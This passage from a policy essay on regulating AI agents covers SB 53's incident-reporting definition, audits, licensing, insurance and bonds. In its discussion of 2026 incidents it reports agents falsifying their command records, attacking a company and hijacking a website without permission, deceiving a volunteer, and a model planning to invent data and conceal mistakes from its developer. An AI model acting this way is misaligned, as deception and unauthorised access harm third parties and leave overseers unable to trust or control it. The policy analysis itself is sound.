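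Singapore's IMDA framework addresses operators most directly, with advice on permissions, human oversight and testing, and it covers unintended errors. NIST announced an AI Agent Standards Initiative in February 2026, which Srinivasan says prioritizes agents' identity and authentication. Neither carries its own penalty, but both could influence liability. Interface's *An Autonomy-Based Classification* (2025) notes that courts consult official guidance and industry standards when deciding whether a company took reasonable care. A phone network that ignored Singapore's advice would therefore find it harder to defend itself, at least in a Singaporean court.

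### Whether SB 53 covered the 2026 incidents

SB 53 requires developers to report a "critical safety incident" to the Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it, or to an appropriate authority within 24 hours if lives are at imminent risk. The definition has four parts:

1. Unauthorised access to a model's weights, or their alteration or theft, that results in death or bodily injury.
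2. Harm from a catastrophic risk that has materialised.
3. Loss of control of a model that causes death or bodily injury.
4. A model deceiving its developer to subvert controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to elicit this, in a way that demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk.

Nobody was hurt in the Hugging Face attack, which rules out the first and third parts. The second requires mass casualties or more than $1 billion in damage, so only the fourth part, on deception, could apply. In *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, Arnold and Llerena (July 2026) thought the attack might meet some of that part's conditions, but probably not all.

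Later evidence strengthens the case on deception. Wijk and colleagues found that some agents had falsified the record of their commands. OpenAI had not designed the test to elicit that deception, since ExploitGym measured hacking skill. The hardest condition to meet is that the incident demonstrates a materially increased catastrophic risk. Hundreds of agents had attacked a real company together without human direction, which is at least some evidence of this. But Arnold and Llerena note that most improvements in a model's abilities also increase the potential for harm, and that this attack fell far short of mass injury.

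The state took the narrower view. Jonathan Snow of the Office of Emergency Services told a hearing in August that the attack "did not meet the threshold", according to Mission Local, a San Francisco news site.

The other cases fit the definition even less well. Anthropic reported no concealment by its models in its four incidents. In the AISI test, an agent deceived a volunteer, but the law covers deception of the developer. Mission Local reports that an incident at Meta and an OpenAI agent's hijacking of a German website in May also fell outside the law.

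One training incident may come closer to meeting California's definition. GPT-5.6 Sol wrote notes instructing itself to conceal mistakes later, and in one it proposed inventing data and being "transparent only if asked". Lemieux and Abouzeid report that a monitor caught this six weeks later. The model was deceiving its developer outside a test, but false data in a training task is weak evidence of a coming catastrophe. California's definition can therefore exclude a break-in that involves no deception, as well as deception that poses no obvious catastrophic risk. New York and Illinois use the same definition.

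In August, OpenAI asked California to extend SB 53 to models in training and evaluation. OpenAI wants reports to cover conduct that could bypass a third party's security controls and compromise its confidential information (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*). That would include the Hugging Face attack and probably most of Anthropic's incidents. It might not include an agent using false identities to manipulate a volunteer, since this may not bypass any security control.

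A broader reporting rule could have helped before the July attack. If the law had given OpenAI 15 days to report the forbidden internet access it noticed in late May, state officials would have heard about it by mid-June, about a month before the attack. It is less certain that they would have understood the warning.

Reporting duties that begin on discovery also give companies a reason not to look for incidents. A 15-day deadline would not have started while Anthropic's January incident was undiscovered in its logs. Arnold and Llerena see a similar problem with duties that depend on a company's own risk assessments. They recommend minimum requirements so that companies cannot avoid reporting by assessing less, and suggest periodic reports, which could be anonymous and aggregated, so that a company does not suffer for finding problems. SB 53 already exempts incident reports from public-records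 requests. The state must publish anonymised summaries each year from January 2027, but the first could contain almost no incidents under the current definition.

### Independent evaluation and licences

SB 53 asks large developers to explain how they use outside evaluators but doesn't require them to hire any. California's earlier bill, SB 1047, would have required annual independent audits and a means of shutting models down. Governor Newsom vetoed it in September 2024. Its sponsor, Scott Wiener, believes it would have covered the Hugging Face incident. The bill might have prompted OpenAI to find weaknesses sooner, though an auditor who visited once a year could easily have missed a message board that appeared in May.

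When evaluation is voluntary, the company decides what evaluators can examine. OpenAI let outside investigators examine its agents' activity from 26 June to 13 July but not the warnings from May. The investigators also agreed not to assess how well OpenAI's safeguards had worked or how well it had responded. A legal right of access would let auditors study the company's decisions as well as its models.

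Licensing would go further by requiring permission before a company trains, tests or releases certain models. A regulator could refuse or withdraw permission without waiting for harm, and the threat of this would deter even a company that could not pay damages. The FTC register in the AI AGENT Act is a mild version of licensing. A licence required only for release would not have covered the model that led the July attack, which was still unreleased, so licensing would have to cover internal testing too.

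The regulator would then need a reliable test for deciding who gets a licence. It could check that a laboratory had isolated its machines and had staff ready to respond to alerts, but not confidently check that a model was aligned. A licence that appeared to certify alignment could make operators less careful.

### Insurance as a price paid in advance

Compulsory insurance makes a company pay for its risk before anything goes wrong. Suppose the contractor with $500,000 must insure the retention agent for the full $2 million of harm it could do, and victims are certain to claim. The premium equals the expected harm plus the insurer's expenses and profit.

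| Oversight | Cost of oversight | Premium if the insurer checks | Contractor's total | Total if everyone pays $100,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | $0 | $100,000 | $100,000 | **$100,000** |
| Log review | $10,000 | $40,000 | $50,000 | $110,000 |
| Human approval | $30,000 | $10,000 | **$40,000** | $130,000 |

Without insurance, the contractor chooses log review. If an insurer checks the contractor's oversight, the contractor chooses human approval, which is best for society. But if the insurer charges everyone the same, the contractor has no reason to pay for any oversight, and the risk rises from 2% to 5%. More people are then harmed, although they are sure to be compensated.

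An insurer that cannot check the contractor's precautions can make the contractor pay the first part of any claim. If the contractor had to pay the first $500,000, it would go back to choosing log review. That would prevent more harm than no oversight, but no more than if the contractor had no insurance.

Premiums also affect managers who expect to leave before a court orders any payment, because the premiums reduce this year's profit. That might have made DuPont's executives take more notice in 1984. But insurers invest premiums until they pay claims, so they can charge less for claims they expect to pay years later. At a 7% return, an expected claim of $40,000 in ten years adds only about $20,000 to today's premium. Insurance also doesn't make up for poor tracing. If victims succeed in only 30% of cases, premiums will fall to match, and log review will again be the contractor's cheapest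 choice.

### What an insurer has to know

To set these premiums, an insurer has to estimate how often agents do harm, how much the harm costs and how much each precaution reduces it. Car insurers can use decades of accident records. Insurers have less to go on with agents, because a developer may replace an agent's model within months and most accidents in private tests never become claims. The insurer could still reward precautions it can verify, such as isolated machines and narrow permissions, even if its estimate of the remaining risk is rough.

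Insurers also need to know whether claims will arrive together. Suppose an insurer covers 1,000 companies, each with a 1% chance of a $2 million claim this year. It expects to pay $20 million. If the accidents are independent, its bill will exceed $40 million in fewer than one year in 500. If all the companies use the same model and a single flaw affects every agent at once, the expected cost is still $20 million, but the insurer faces a 1% chance of a $2 billion bill. It would have to hold far more money in reserve and charge its customers for doing so.

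Britain's rules for automated vehicles are a possible model for agents. Insurers pay victims promptly, then recover the money from whoever was responsible, such as the manufacturer. Interface proposes something similar for agents, with more liability moving to developers as agents become more autonomous. This would spare victims a long dispute over which company was at fault. However, cars differ from agents in that they have registration plates and usually crash one or a few at a time. Police can also easily check whether a car is insured, while few websites can check whether an agent is.

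Insurers have so far mainly covered risks they can measure. In January 2026, Verisk, which drafts standard policy wording for many US insurers, introduced optional exclusions that let insurers remove generative AI losses from ordinary liability policies. A solvent company without this cover has a stronger reason to be careful because it bears the loss itself, but the victims of an insolvent company get nothing.

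In 2025, the start-up Armilla began offering cover through Lloyd's of London for losses from AI tools that perform worse than expected. The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, which launched the same year, combines insurance for agents with audits against its own standard. Audits let an insurer charge careful companies less. These products are too new for anyone to know whether they reduce accidents, and a measured fall in a chatbot's accuracy is much easier to insure against than a misaligned agent's attack on a stranger. If a law required cover that no insurer would sell, it would in effect ban the activity.

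Bonds suit some risks that insurance handles badly. A company deposits money, or pays a financial firm to guarantee it, and loses the money if it does harm or breaks a rule. US law requires mining companies to post bonds that they recover after restoring the land. A regulator could similarly hold $20,000 from the travel company whose debt-collecting agent keeps running after the company closes, and return the money once the company proves it has shut the agent down. The company's owners or creditors would then have a reason to shut it down. No company could afford a bond large enough to cover a catastrophe.

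### The case against regulating early

Regulators may require the wrong things because they know too little. *Trust but Verify* (2026), a Carnegie Endowment report on SB 53, calls this an "evidence dilemma", in which acting early can entrench ineffective policies and waiting can leave people exposed to serious risks. SB 53 requires developers to disclose their practices, so that later rules can draw on better evidence. Disclosure is a sensible response to new risks, but regulators already know enough to require some precautions. For example, they could require that hacking tests not reach outside systems without permission. This rule does not depend on any theory of misalignment, and each laboratory could choose its own method of isolation.

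Some scholars doubt that agents need many new rules. According to The Regulatory Review, Maarten Herbosch argues that tort law needs only targeted changes, since courts already handle similar causation problems in medical negligence cases. Deven Desai and Mark Riedl think computer science can address many concerns better than new legal rules, for example by having agents explain their plans before they act. Both points are persuasive for a shopping agent whose user can sue or cancel, but less so for a laboratory accident in which the victim has no contract with the developer and may never notice the harm.

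Small firms face a different problem, because much of the cost of compliance does not shrink with the size of the business. The European Commission estimates this cost at €23,850 to €40,400 each for certain high-risk systems, according to *EU AI Act High-Risk Deadline Extended to 2027* (Mills, 2026). If a company uses such a system for five years, that is roughly €4,800 to €8,100 a year, which is worth paying to prevent €50,000 of expected harm a year but not to prevent €1,000. *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* (Raposo, 2026) argues that the AI Act demands too much of high-risk systems and that the 2026 amendments mostly postponed deadlines without fixing this.

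SB 53 reserves its main duties for developers with more than $500 million in revenue. This threshold spares start-ups the cost of those duties, but it also exempts a small company whose model is dangerous. Basing duties on what an agent can do would target the risk better. A start-up that gives an agent access to bank accounts could then face stricter rules than a large company whose agent only summarises meetings.

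Rules can also become outdated quickly. SB 53's definition of an incident did not cover the most prominent accident of its first year, and its computing threshold may miss capable models if developers learn to train them with less computing power. From 2027, California's Department of Technology must recommend updates to the law's main definitions every year, but the legislature still has to act on them. Arnold and Llerena would give regulators limited power to revise reporting rules themselves. That would be faster, but companies would be less certain about what they will have to report.
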